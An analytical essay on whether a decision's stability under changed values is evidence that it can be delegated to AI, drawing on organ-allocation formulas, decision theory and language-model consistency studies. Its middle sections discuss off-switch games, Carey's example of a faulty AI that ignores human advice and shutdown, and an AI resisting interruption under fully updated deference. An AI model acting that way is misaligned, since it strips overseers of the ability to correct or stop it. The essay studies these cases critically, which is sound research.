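# Is a decision's stability under perturbed values evidence that it can be delegated to AI?

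## What it means for a decision to be stable, and why that might matter

A decision is stable under a set of changes if it stays the same under all of them, or under a stated share of them. The changes may be to the wording of a case, to the model that decides it, or to the values by which it decides. Policy analysts and engineers make such changes to see how far a recommendation depends on disputable assumptions. For AI systems, these tests also bear on delegation, which means letting the system's decision take effect without a person deciding the case. Stability may suggest that nobody needs to check a decision, but a mistaken decision can also be stable, in which case its stability shows only that the system is confident.

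Organ transplantation is a case in which values are expressed as numbers. When a donor lung becomes available in the United States, a published formula ranks the patients who could receive it, using weights set by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient could until recently get up to 25 points for a poor chance of surviving the wait, up to 25 for good prospects after the transplant, 15 for traits that make a matching donor hard to find, 20 for being under 18, 5 for having once donated an organ, and 10 for being close to the donor hospital. In November 2025 the board voted to raise the points for closeness to 15 and reduce all the others proportionally, which lowered the points for being under 18 from 20 to 18.89.

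Suppose an AI did this ranking for two patients: a girl of 15 with 57 points, 20 of them for her age, and a man of 50 with 43. Some people think 20 is too many. If the age allowance drops to 18.89 and nothing else changes, she still comes first, as she does at 15 and at 10. The man overtakes her only when it falls below 6. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis* uses the term "weight stability interval" for the range over which one weight can move without changing the ranking.

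Somebody who would give the young 20 points and somebody who would give them 10 have a real disagreement about fairness between generations. They don't have to settle it before this lung goes to this girl. Put generally, if no reasonable change of values alters the verdict, a dispute about values is no reason to keep the decision from the AI. (Decision theorists get to the same place through the value of information, the expected gain from learning the correct values before deciding, which is zero when nothing one could learn would change the choice.)

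Civil servants already reason this way. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) has stakeholders score the options in a workshop, record the disagreements they cannot resolve, and then test whether those disagreements have any practical effect. If the same option keeps winning, this "gives confidence" in choosing it. In the guide's own example, however, changing the weights changes the winner. Option A initially leads option C by 85 to 78.5, but C leads by 83 to 82.5 when the weight on one criterion rises from 50 to 60 percent and the weights on two others fall by 5 percentage points each.

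The strength of the argument depends on which changes somebody tried. The 2025 revision of the lung formula multiplied every weight except the one on distance by 17/18. Two patients equally far from the donor hospital therefore keep their order by arithmetic alone, whatever their ages or illnesses (rounding aside). Changing the allowance for under-18s does not test all of age's influence, because age also enters both survival estimates for patients aged 12 and over. Changing the existing weights also cannot test a consideration that the formula omits, such as whether the patient has children to support.

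### Five tests that share a name

People use "stability" for the results of at least five different procedures.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | The random choices a language model makes as it writes | The case, its wording, the model and its values |
| Rewording the case | The phrasing, order or narration | The model and, if the rewording is careful, the relevant facts |
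| Adding noise to the parameters | The model's internal numbers | The case and its wording; the values only perhaps |
| Changing the values | The weight on a consideration, or the moral theory | The case and the beliefs about its facts |
| Asking other models | Training, parameters and values, all at once | The case and its wording |

Asking again is the easiest of these and the least informative. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three language models from late 2025 the same table of gene-activity statistics ten times, asked for a list of twenty genes, and compared the results with a standard statistical program's list. Each model was perfectly consistent across its ten runs, but only Gemini 3's list matched the program's exactly. GPT-5.2's list had an overlap of 0.14 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.5's had none.

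Riasat also tried two wordings of much the same request. The overlap between a model's two lists was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. Gemini 3, which had matched the program, therefore changed its list the most, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had missed it entirely, didn't change its list at all. Three models and one pair of prompts are too few to support a general rule. One wording also stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini 3 may just have followed a changed instruction. Rewording tests are prone to this problem, because the answer should change if the new wording alters something that matters.

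Adding noise to a model's parameters changes the model making the decision but not the case it is deciding. *Robustness quantification* (2025) does a version of this for classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that use an explicit probability distribution. The method finds the smallest change to the distribution that alters a given prediction, and treats the prediction as more reliable when that change is larger. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) proves that it is enough to check one condition, stated in terms of the lowest expected value across the whole set of changed distributions, instead of trying each distribution in turn. The test is less clean for large language models because their parameters encode knowledge and preferences together, so noise may disturb either.

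Only a change of values bears directly on the argument about the girl and the lung. It is easy to change a weight in a published formula without changing the case. With a language model, the usual method is to write the new weight into the request, which also rewords the case.

Asking other models changes so much at once that their agreement is hard to interpret. In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier considers two competing explanations for why models agree, that they track the truth or that they share an error.

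### Whether the values matter, whether the verdict is correct, whether to delegate

If the transplant argument works, it shows whether the disagreement about values matters to this decision. Whether the decision is correct and whether the AI may make it without a person are two separate questions.

Kidney allocation has produced a ranking that was stable across values but wrong. Waiting time counts heavily in the ranking, and for many patients it could start once their estimated kidney function had fallen low enough. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* explains that some versions of the estimate included race, which could overstate how well a Black patient's kidneys worked and so delay the start. If two patients are the same age and have been equally ill for equally long, but one has lost two years of waiting time to the formula, that patient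 ranks lower under any positive weight on waiting time, whatever the weight on age. The error was in a measurement, so varying the values would never have revealed it. Since January 2023, a new rule has let affected patients recover the lost time. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues counted 21,119 candidates with corrected waiting times by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*.

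An unstable decision can also be correct. In the UK government illustration, the values matter because a modest reweighting puts C ahead of A. If the group's original weights were right, A was still the correct choice. Its instability is a reason to take care over the weights, but it isn't evidence of a mistake.

A stable decision may still be a poor one to delegate, even if most people would agree with the answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between invented kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Each model judged 14 pairs of patients 60 times. Among people, 17.31 percent of answers were for the less popular patient. For the eight models in the comparison, the figure ranged from 0.24 to 6.19 percent. The models were therefore steady on questions whose answers depend on values that people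 disagree about. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with *fewer* dependents, against most human respondents. Dickerson and colleagues also worry that a system that returns the same answer each time hides reasonable disagreement and makes the outcome harder for the people affected to contest. That concern would remain even if every model sided with the majority.

The lung rules allow for challenges. A hospital can ask a review board for an exception to a patient's score, and the 2025 weights expire after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently after public comment. Ranking every patient correctly would not give an AI the authority to skip these steps.

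Delegation can also be sensible when the agent's values are somewhat off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who hire financial advisers, whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more than they do. The paper models the choice to delegate as depending on the agent's values, its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the options and problems open to it. On this analysis, it can be rational to delegate one kind of decision to a misaligned agent, but delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment.

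### How much a stable verdict should count

Stability is evidence of correctness only so far as correct decisions are stable more often than wrong ones. This is the ordinary rule for evidence, and Dethier applies it to agreement among models: a finding supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stable})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

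The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of stability.

In an invented example, an AI decides 100 cases and gets 80 right, so before any test the odds that a given decision is correct are 4 to 1. If 90 percent of the correct decisions and 30 percent of the wrong ones pass a stability test, then 72 correct and 6 wrong decisions pass. Correct decisions are three times as likely to pass as wrong ones, so the odds that a stable decision is correct rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. The 22 decisions that fail are mostly wrong (14 against 8), so it would be worth having a person review them.

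If wrong decisions also pass 90 percent of the time, 72 correct and 18 wrong decisions pass. The ratio is then 1, and the odds that a passing decision is correct are 4 to 1, the same as before the test. The 10 decisions that fail have the same mix, 8 correct and 2 wrong. Ninety percent of decisions are stable, but their stability doesn't help identify which ones to trust. The ratio can even drop below 1 if a system's answers waver on hard cases that it gets right, while it applies some bad rule without exception.

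Passing the stability test multiplies the odds that a decision is correct by the share of correct decisions that are stable divided by the share of wrong decisions that are stable. The first share can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio is at most 1 divided by the second share. If 30 percent of wrong decisions are stable, passing the test multiplies the odds by at most 3.33. Knowing that 99 percent of a system's correct answers are stable is therefore less useful than knowing what share of its wrong answers are stable.

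Multiplying the ratios of several tests can overstate their combined evidence. Two tests with a ratio of 3 each have a joint ratio of 9 if passing one makes passing the other no more likely, both among correct decisions and among wrong ones. If exactly the same decisions pass both, the joint ratio is still 3. Dethier, following Myrvold, writes the joint ratio as the product of the separate ratios times a correction for how strongly the results are correlated under each hypothesis.

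The simplest stable error comes from a rule that always answers "no". *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) points out that a classifier that puts every case in the same class "trivially satisfies stability" but is useless, so the paper calls a prediction robust only if it is both stable and correct. If the "no" rule handles 100 requests for a place on a waiting list, and doctors ought to refuse 80 of them, it gets 80 right and wrongly turns away 20 patients. The answers are still "no" if we reword a request, double the weight on age or ask a thousand times. Correct and wrong refusals are both stable with probability 1, so the ratio of those probabilities is exactly 1.

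A system can respond to its cases and still have this problem. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) explains how with a small model from control theory, in which each new state is a fixed multiple of the last one plus a constant and some noise. If the multiple is one half and the constant is 1, then without noise the state settles at 2 from any starting point, because each step halves the remaining distance. The effect of a small push soon fades for the same reason. But this convergence doesn't guarantee that 2 is on the correct side of the line between yes and no.

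Okutomi then looked for signs that confident errors are more fragile than confident correct answers, by adding noise to the numerical representations of input words in three small open models and measuring how far their internal states moved. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average movement was 16.82 on 40 questions with confident correct answers and 17.11 on 40 with confident wrong ones, a gap well within sampling error. The other two models showed no clear gap either. The test is indirect because the labels came from GPT-4.1 mini's answers rather than those of the models tested, and because it measured internal movement rather than changed verdicts. Estimating the ratio itself requires counting how many right and wrong answers change on cases where the right answer is known.

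## What decision theory says about stability and delegation

In the transplant example, the girl ranks above the man whenever the allowance for her age is more than 6 points. If the people responsible can agree only that the allowance should be between 0 and 20 points, and they treat every value in that range as equally plausible, she ranks above him for 70 percent of the values.

Policy analysts compute such shares, often with many weights in doubt at once, using stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the procedure that *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes, a computer repeatedly draws a set of weights at random from the sets people are willing to consider and ranks the options by them. An option's "rank acceptability index"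 is the probability that it takes a given place, or, in the wording of *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013), the "share of parameters" that puts it there. The share for first place is a natural measure of stability under value perturbation, since at 100 percent none of the weightings considered would change the winner.

SMAA also gives the average of the weights under which each option wins. Here the average allowance is 13 when the girl wins and 3 when the man wins. A doctor who thinks an allowance of 3 is indefensible has a reason to discount the 30 percent of weightings that favour the man.

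The share depends heavily on which weightings are included. If the allowance may lie anywhere from 10 to 20, the girl wins under all of them, and if it may lie anywhere from 0 to 12, she wins under half, though nothing about either patient has changed. Pelegrina and Pelissari deliberately use this freedom. Their version of SMAA gives more influence to simulated rankings that treat two groups of people more equally, so its acceptability figures already reflect a view about fairness. That is reasonable, but it means that a report of "90 percent stable" always depends on somebody's judgement about which values to include and how much weight to give them.

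### What a changed verdict costs

The value of information takes account of how much is at stake when the verdict changes, as well as how often it changes. Write $\theta$ for the correct values, about which the decision-maker is unsure, and $u(a,\theta)$ for how good option $a$ is if $\theta$ is correct. Then

$$\text{value of information} = E_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

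The first term is the average result of learning the correct values and then choosing. The second is the best average result of choosing now. The difference can't be negative, because somebody who learns the correct values can still pick the option she would have picked without learning them. It is zero exactly when the decision is completely stable, meaning that the option she would pick now is at least as good as every other under all the values she considers possible (ignoring any with probability zero).

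Unless a decision is completely stable, its acceptability share does not determine the value of information. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) object to sensitivity measures based only on how likely a decision is to change. They argue that these measures can dramatically overstate how sensitive a medical decision problem is, because the accompanying change in payoff is often small.

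The transplant example illustrates this, if we assume that points measure what matters. Under the 30 percent of weightings that favour the man, he leads by 3 points on average. Learning the right allowance before choosing is therefore worth 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points, on scores of around 50. A panel might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify a week's work.

The opposite mistake, being reassured by a high acceptability share, is also possible and more worrying for delegation. Suppose option A beats option B by 10 points under 99 percent of weightings and loses by 500 under the remaining 1 percent. A is the better bet by 4.9 points on average, and its acceptability share is 99 percent. Yet learning the correct values is worth 5 points, more than five times as much as in the transplant case, where the share was 70 percent. If the rare loss were 1,000 points, B would be the better bet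 even though A still won under 99 percent of weightings.

Delegating whenever the acceptability share exceeds a threshold, such as 95 percent, is a poor rule unless choosing wrongly would be about as bad under the values that oppose the decision as under those that favor it. Comparing these losses requires a common scale. Points in a formula provide one, but rival moral theories may not.

Calculating the value of perfect information also assumes that a person could find out the correct values. A hospital can't look them up, and holding a consultation, asking the patient or convening an ethics committee might each leave the question open. The result is therefore an upper limit on what any of these steps is worth.

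### When an AI gains by asking first

The same quantity appears in a well-known model of whether an AI would let a person switch it off. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot has a plan whose worth to a person is $U$. The robot is trying to do what is best for her but isn't sure what $U$ is. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If she knows her own interests, she lets the plan go ahead when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of $U$ and 0, and the gain from waiting is

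$$E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

This gain is the value of information for a choice between two options, a parallel the paper also draws. If the plan looks good on average, the gain equals the probability that the plan is harmful times the average harm when it is. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, and zero if $U$ has the same sign in every case the robot considers possible.

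In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice but doesn't know how much she would like it. The first two rows below use Neth's figures, and the last adds a case in which every possible value favours booking. Rob treats all values within each range as equally likely.

| Possible worth of the hotel to Alice | Share of values that favour booking | Book now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
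|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 110 | 100% | 60 | 60 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the share of values under which booking is better rises by half, while the gain from asking falls to a sixteenth of what it was. At 90 percent Rob still has a reason to ask, but even a small drawback to asking would outweigh it.

One drawback of asking is that Alice's answer may be wrong, or Rob may mishear it, a possibility Neth discusses. Suppose "yes" and "no" get swapped at a fixed rate, regardless of the stakes. Asking then beats booking outright if fewer than about 31 percent of answers are wrong with the first range, or fewer than about 1.2 percent with the second. When all the values favour booking, any chance of error makes asking the worse choice.

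Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a much clearer idea than the toddler of what it should do, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Their own model of human error is milder than a fixed rate of swapped answers, because people in it err mostly when little is at stake. The robot still has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less reason when the person makes more errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the role of the robot's uncertainty for several models of imperfect people. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

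An AI that finds its own decision stable has the least reason to let anyone check it. If its beliefs about people's values are sound, people lose nothing when it skips the check, since a check would only have confirmed the decision or introduced a mistake. This argument holds only if those beliefs are sound, because the AI uses them to estimate the gain from asking.

The link between stability and not asking also depends on the kind of agent. The standard proof that free information never hurts, which Neth credits to I. J. Good, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that an agent that gives special weight to the worst case may turn down free information, since evidence can mislead. Exact revision by those rules is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system could at best approximate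 it. Either kind of agent might not ask Alice even though her answer could change its decision, and an observer couldn't tell its silence from stability.

### When the AI is wrong about what people might value

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied to the off-switch result with a game in which a programming error removes the AI's reason to listen. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework to which the off-switch game belongs, in which an AI tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.)

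The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one whose worth depends on a fact about the person's values, $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and known only to the person. The risky action's true worth is $2 - 52\theta$, so 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. For an AI with the right formula, the best choice therefore depends on $\theta$. Without information about $\theta$, it would choose the safe action and get 1. If it follows a person who gives good instructions, it gets 1.5 on average.

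In one game out of ten, however, the AI has a sign error and uses $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54. The risky action then beats the safe one under both values of $\theta$. The AI expects to gain nothing by listening, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. Adding a shutdown instruction makes no difference, since the faulty AI has no more reason to follow that than any other advice. In 5 percent of games, the AI has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50. Those games lower the average result by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this, because no game yields more than 2.

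A stability test on Carey's game varies $\theta$ and checks whether the AI's choice changes. The sound AI fails this test, and the faulty one passes. If the sound AI then follows good instructions, all its decisions are correct, while half of the faulty AI's are wrong. That makes the likelihood ratio of stability about 0.05. Carey built the game to make a point, so this figure should not be taken as an estimate for real systems. But the game shows how an error can produce stability by removing the possibility that should have made the AI hesitate.

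Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning the AI's starting beliefs about what people might value, could have the same effect as an error in the formula. An AI that had the right formula but was certain that $\theta$ is 0 would compare 2 with 1 and have no reason to ask.

One remedy in the paper is to build in obedience to the shutdown instruction, so that the AI doesn't decide whether to follow it. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it ignores the recommendation. This earns 1 with a sound AI and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The protection disappears if the AI can get around the point at which a person could stop it. Carey also tries rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown, and finds that too large a reward makes even a sound AI shut down, while a reward that exactly compensates it can fail if avoiding the button brings any small advantage. Carey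 recommends looking for shutdown mechanisms that rely on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module. The same reasoning applies to a rule that refers unstable decisions to a person, because if the AI's own list of possible values determines what counts as unstable, a bad list disables the rule.

A related problem is called "fully updated deference". An AI that starts out unsure of human values can learn about them by watching people, and as it learns, it has less to gain from asking. Eventually it has learned everything its starting beliefs allow. Its growing confidence reflects knowledge if those beliefs gave some probability to the correct values and it reasoned well. But if they left the correct values out, the AI settles on other values, and its decisions may become just as stable. It might also resist interruption long before it finishes learning, if it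 can foresee that it will later be able to pursue its eventual estimate of human values better than people would.

Researchers disagree about how damaging this is. Defenders of the uncertainty approach say the bad prior causes the problem, not the updating, and that an AI which has correctly worked out what people want is right to act on it. Critics answer that people wanted the off switch because nobody knows how to write a prior that is sure to include the right values. The critics have the stronger argument about delegation, because a person deciding whether to trust the AI can't tell from its growing stability whether it has correctly worked out what people want or started from a bad prior.

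Some uncertainty about values might also be permanent, because no observation by the AI or anyone else could resolve it. The AI's verdict would then still change from one set of values to another, but it would gain nothing by asking, so it would act on an average of the possibilities. An AI may therefore stop asking because the answer wouldn't change its decision or because it expects no informative answer, and the decision is stable in the sense used here only in the first case.

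### Delegating one decision and delegating all of them

In the off-switch game the AI decides whether to consult the person. Herrmann and colleagues look at the choice from the person's side, and begin with an agent that shares her values but has different beliefs. Their question is when she should be willing to hand it any decision whatever. The answer, which they take from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues, is a condition called total trust:

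$$E_\pi\big[X \mid E(X) \ge t\big] \ge t$$

Here $E_\pi$ is the person's expectation and $E(X)$ is the agent's expectation of $X$. For every quantity $X$ and threshold $t$, if she learns that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she must also expect $X$ to be at least $t$.

In one of the paper's examples, a person thinks two states of the world, *a* and *b*, are equally likely. She can bet on one of them herself or delegate the bet to an agent. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 1. The agent gives *a* a probability of 80 percent if *a* is true, and gives *b* a probability of 90 percent if *b* is true. If she bets herself, her expected winnings are 0. If she delegates, they are 1, because the agent always finds the true state more likely and bets on it.

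Once values can differ too, the condition for delegating everything is much harder to meet. The paper proves that she should be willing to hand over every decision only if, on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would come to share its preferences between options. Suppose she would then prefer option *a* to option *b*, but the agent prefers *b*. Now consider a decision between two options that have identical results unless the agent has those beliefs and values, in which case one leads to *a* and the other to *b*. The agent would pick the one that leads to *b*, so she would do better to keep that decision for herself. A single difference in ranking is therefore enough to rule out delegating everything, provided the range of possible decisions is rich enough to include ones like this.

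This limits what a record of stable decisions can justify. If two sets of values rank even one pair of options differently, a rich enough range of decisions includes some where they favor different choices. A hospital might find that every plausible weighting supports an AI's choices among lung patients. That would be a reason not to argue about weights for those patients, but not a reason to let the AI set the hospital's budget.

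The requirement is much weaker for a single kind of decision. Suppose the only decisions to come are bets on rain, each of which costs $x$ and pays 1 if it rains. The person thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The agent's estimate will be either 60 or 40 percent, and she believes it is far too timid: rain is certain if the estimate is 60 percent and impossible if it is 40 percent. At a price between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects the agent to buy the bet only when it will win. At 0.5, for instance, she expects to earn 0.25 on average by delegating, against 0 on her own. At lower or higher prices, she would make the same choice as the agent without knowing its estimate. She should therefore delegate these bets at any price, even though she would disagree with the agent about some of them once she learned its estimate. If the estimate were 60 percent and the price 0.9, she would want to buy, and the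 agent would refuse.

### A worked example with a box and an adviser

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a game simple enough to turn into a test of stability. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and she gets 0 if she leaves it shut. Opening gives her 2 on average, so without advice she always opens it. Her adviser, Bob, looks into a different box and learns one amount that hers does not contain. But he decides based on his own payoff from opening, which is equally likely to be hers plus 4 or hers minus 3.

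The paper lists the result in all twelve equally likely situations. Added up, they give Alice 23/12, or about 1.92, if she leaves the decision to Bob. This is slightly less than the 2.00 she gets by always opening, so she should not delegate. (The totals in the paper's main text omit two of the gains in its list, a 3 and an 8, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

The paper's example doesn't include a stability test, but we can add one by treating +4 and −3 as two candidate corrections to what Alice values, equally likely to be right. She may enjoy surprises, which would make opening the box worth more than the money, or dislike the bother of opening it, which would make opening worth less. An adviser that knows one amount is not in the box can check whether its verdict stays the same under both corrections.

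| Amount the adviser has ruled out | Average payoff from opening | With +4 | With −3 | Is the verdict stable? | Gain from learning the right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | Yes: open | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −1.5 | No | 0.75 |
| 8 | −1 | 3 | −4 | No | 1.5 |

The last column follows from the formula for the value of information. With 8 ruled out, opening the box is worth 3 or −4, which averages −0.5, so without more information it is best to leave the box shut for 0. Somebody who knew the right correction would open the box if the correction was +4 and leave it shut if the correction was −3, averaging 1.5. With 3 ruled out, opening the box already averages 2, and knowing the correction would raise the average to 2.75.

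Now suppose the true correction is 0, so Alice cares only about the money. An adviser with exactly her values opens the box when it has ruled out −5 or 3 and refuses when it has ruled out 8. It earns her an average of (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or 2.33, compared with 2.00 for always opening. The gain of 0.33 comes entirely from refusing when 8 is ruled out, which is an unstable decision. The only stable decision is to open the box in a case where Alice would have opened it anyway.

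If she delegated the stable decisions and went on opening the box in the cases she kept, she would therefore still earn 2.00. To earn 2.33, she needs to know which amount the adviser has ruled out. In this game, referring unstable cases to a person helps only if the person is also told what the adviser has learned.

The choice of corrections matters even more. If the corrections are +4 and +6 instead of +4 and −3, opening is worth 9.5 or 11.5 with −5 ruled out, 5.5 or 7.5 with 3 ruled out, and 3 or 5 with 8 ruled out. Every decision is stable, and learning the right correction has a value of 0 in each case. But if the true correction is still 0, opening the box with 8 ruled out has an expected payoff of −1, so one of the three stable decisions is wrong. Both new corrections overvalue opening, whereas the true correction lay between the original two. A wider range on the same side, such as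 +4 to +40, would not have exposed the mistake either. Good coverage therefore requires perturbations that include the direction in which the values are off, and adding more perturbations doesn't make up for leaving that direction out.

### Why an unstable decision may be the one to delegate

In the box game, the stable case was safe to delegate, but delegating it gained nothing. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, find something similar in a model where the uncertainty is about facts. A designer must decide who gets a treatment that is worth +1 to the people it helps and −1 to those it harms. The designer knows what share of each group, such as an age band, the treatment helps. An AI could use detailed records to choose which individuals to treat, but it might be aligned with the designer or working against them. The designer fixes how many people in each group get the treatment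 and limits how informative the records can be.

If the treatment helps half of a group, treating everybody and treating nobody both average 0, while perfect selection would average 0.5. If it helps 90 percent, treating everybody already averages 0.8, and perfect selection adds only 0.1. Fudenberg and Liang show that a designer who is concerned enough about the worst case relies on the AI only in groups close to the halfway mark, where the choice is least settled. A designer who tolerates more risk also relies on it in groups where the answer is clearer.

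Caution points this way because the designer can limit the damage more easily when the treatment helps about half the group. By withholding the data that would identify the people most likely to be harmed, the designer can keep even a hostile AI's choices close to random. Treating a patient picked at random loses only 0.1 on average in a group where the treatment helps 45 percent, but 0.8 in a group where it helps 10 percent. In groups that the treatment is unlikely to help, the model's optimal restrictions therefore never limit how well the records can identify people who would benefit, but may limit how well they identify people who would be harmed.

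This theoretical result does not contradict the argument that stable decisions need no debate about values, because everybody in the model agrees that benefit is good and the unsettled question is which patients will benefit. But it counts against inferring that a decision should be handed over first because it is safe to hand over.

Access to more options can also be a reason to delegate to an agent. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. They share the same values, beliefs and rule for opening boxes. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 on her own and 1.9 by delegating to Bob. Checking whether the decision about any one box changes when the values are slightly perturbed would not have revealed this advantage. Wider access can also hurt the person delegating, since some of the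 agent's extra options may be much worse.

### More options and stronger optimisation

Even a well-designed stability test covers only the options the AI was given. Suppose a council is considering plans for 10, 20 or 30 street lights. On a safety-only view, each light is worth 1 point. A broader view also counts lost sleep and disturbed wildlife, harms that grow faster than the number of lights, so $x$ lights are worth $x - x^2/100$. The three plans score 10, 20 and 30 on the safety-only view, and 9, 16 and 21 on the broader view. The 30-light plan scores highest on both views, so the council doesn't need to decide how much weight to give sleep and wildlife.

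If an AI can instead choose any number of lights up to 100, the safety-only view favours 100 and the broader view favours 50. On the broader view, 100 lights are worth nothing, which is worse than the smallest of the original plans. The values and the size of the disagreement between them are the same as before, but the wider range lets the AI pursue safety far enough for the other consideration to matter.

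Writers on AI risk call the general version of this claim "value fragility": slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when something powerful optimises hard for one of them. Some conclude that a superintelligent system with slightly wrong values would produce a future people would find nearly worthless. The claim isn't true of all values. Somebody who wants at least one paperclip and somebody who wants as many as possible will both be content in a world full of them. An agent that gives some weight to what others want may also leave them a lot while pursuing its own goals. Nobody has shown how extreme the optimisation has to be before slightly different values lead to very different outcomes. An assistant with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness may behave much like a properly helpful one as long as it chooses among ordinary replies.

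For delegation, the debate matters more as a warning about changes of scope than as a forecast. If a council tests its AI on three plans and later lets it draw up plans of its own, the test results don't carry over, even if the AI's values haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related effect in simulations of their game. Giving the robot a set incentive to wait for a person sacrificed more value when the robot had more actions to choose from. So as the range of options grows, oversight sacrifices more value and the earlier stability results stop applying.

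### Stability and a unique best answer

A theorem about clustering shows how a procedure can be stable for reasons unrelated to being right. Clustering programs sort data into groups of similar items, such as customers with similar habits, and the user usually has to choose the number of groups. One popular method is to run the program on repeated samples and pick a number for which the groupings barely change. The rationale is that a wrong number should make the groupings unstable, because the program has to split a real group at random if the number is too high and merge some at random if it is too low.

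Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this is mistaken for a large class of programs that minimise a score, such as the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group. If exactly one grouping has the lowest possible score for the whole population, then any program that reliably approaches the lowest score is stable once the samples are large enough. The proof does not assume that this grouping matches the real groups. They also show that the program is unstable if several groupings tie for the lowest score because the data are symmetric, meaning that mirroring the data leaves it looking the same but swaps one best grouping for another.

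Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no groups, yet two common clustering methods, k-means and k-medians, are stable on them for any number of groups. This is because, for each number of groups, only the division of the line into equal parts has the lowest score.

Another of their examples has points spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with half in each stretch, so there are plainly two groups. Asking for three groups gives an unstable result, because splitting the left-hand stretch is exactly as good as splitting the right-hand one. Here the test works as intended. But if slightly more than half of the points lie on the right, splitting the right-hand stretch becomes the single best answer, and the program settles on the same three groups every time, even though three is still wrong.

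The claim that ties always cause instability was at first only a conjecture, but a later proof covers k-means. *Stability of Clustering* (Simon, 2007) reports that k-means is stable if and only if the best grouping is unique.

The theorem is about new samples of data, not new values, and Ben-David and colleagues stress that it doesn't contradict earlier results on programs that learn from correctly labelled examples. Applying it directly to a language model would be a stretch, but the mechanism is the same as in Carey's game, where the faulty AI had a single best action by its own formula and kept choosing it. Ben-David and colleagues also think real data are hardly ever perfectly symmetric. If they are right, then with enough data almost any number of groups passes the stability test, including the wrong ones.

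## Agreement across moral theories

Most of the tests so far changed a weight or a correction within a single moral theory. Replacing the whole theory is a much larger value perturbation. Utilitarianism ranks actions by the total well-being they produce for everyone affected. Deontological theories rank them by duties and prohibitions, some of which hold regardless of the consequences. A decision that stays the same when one theory replaces the other seems to have passed a harder test than the decisions in the girl and lung cases did.

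Philosophers discuss such switches as cases of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory or weighting of values is correct. They have proposed several rules for acting under this uncertainty, all of which start from how likely a person thinks each theory is to be right (her credences).

Suppose a clinic has one dose of a scarce drug and three patients who need it. Ada and Ben would each gain 20 years of life, and Cho would gain 5. Ada is the most ill and arrived first, Cho is second in both respects, and Ben is last. The doctor is unsure which of three moral theories is right. The scores below show how "choiceworthy" each patient is under each theory, assuming for now that a point means the same in every row.

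| Theory | Credence | Ada | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most years | 45% | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Help the most ill first | 35% | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| First come, first served | 20% | 10 | 0 | 5 |

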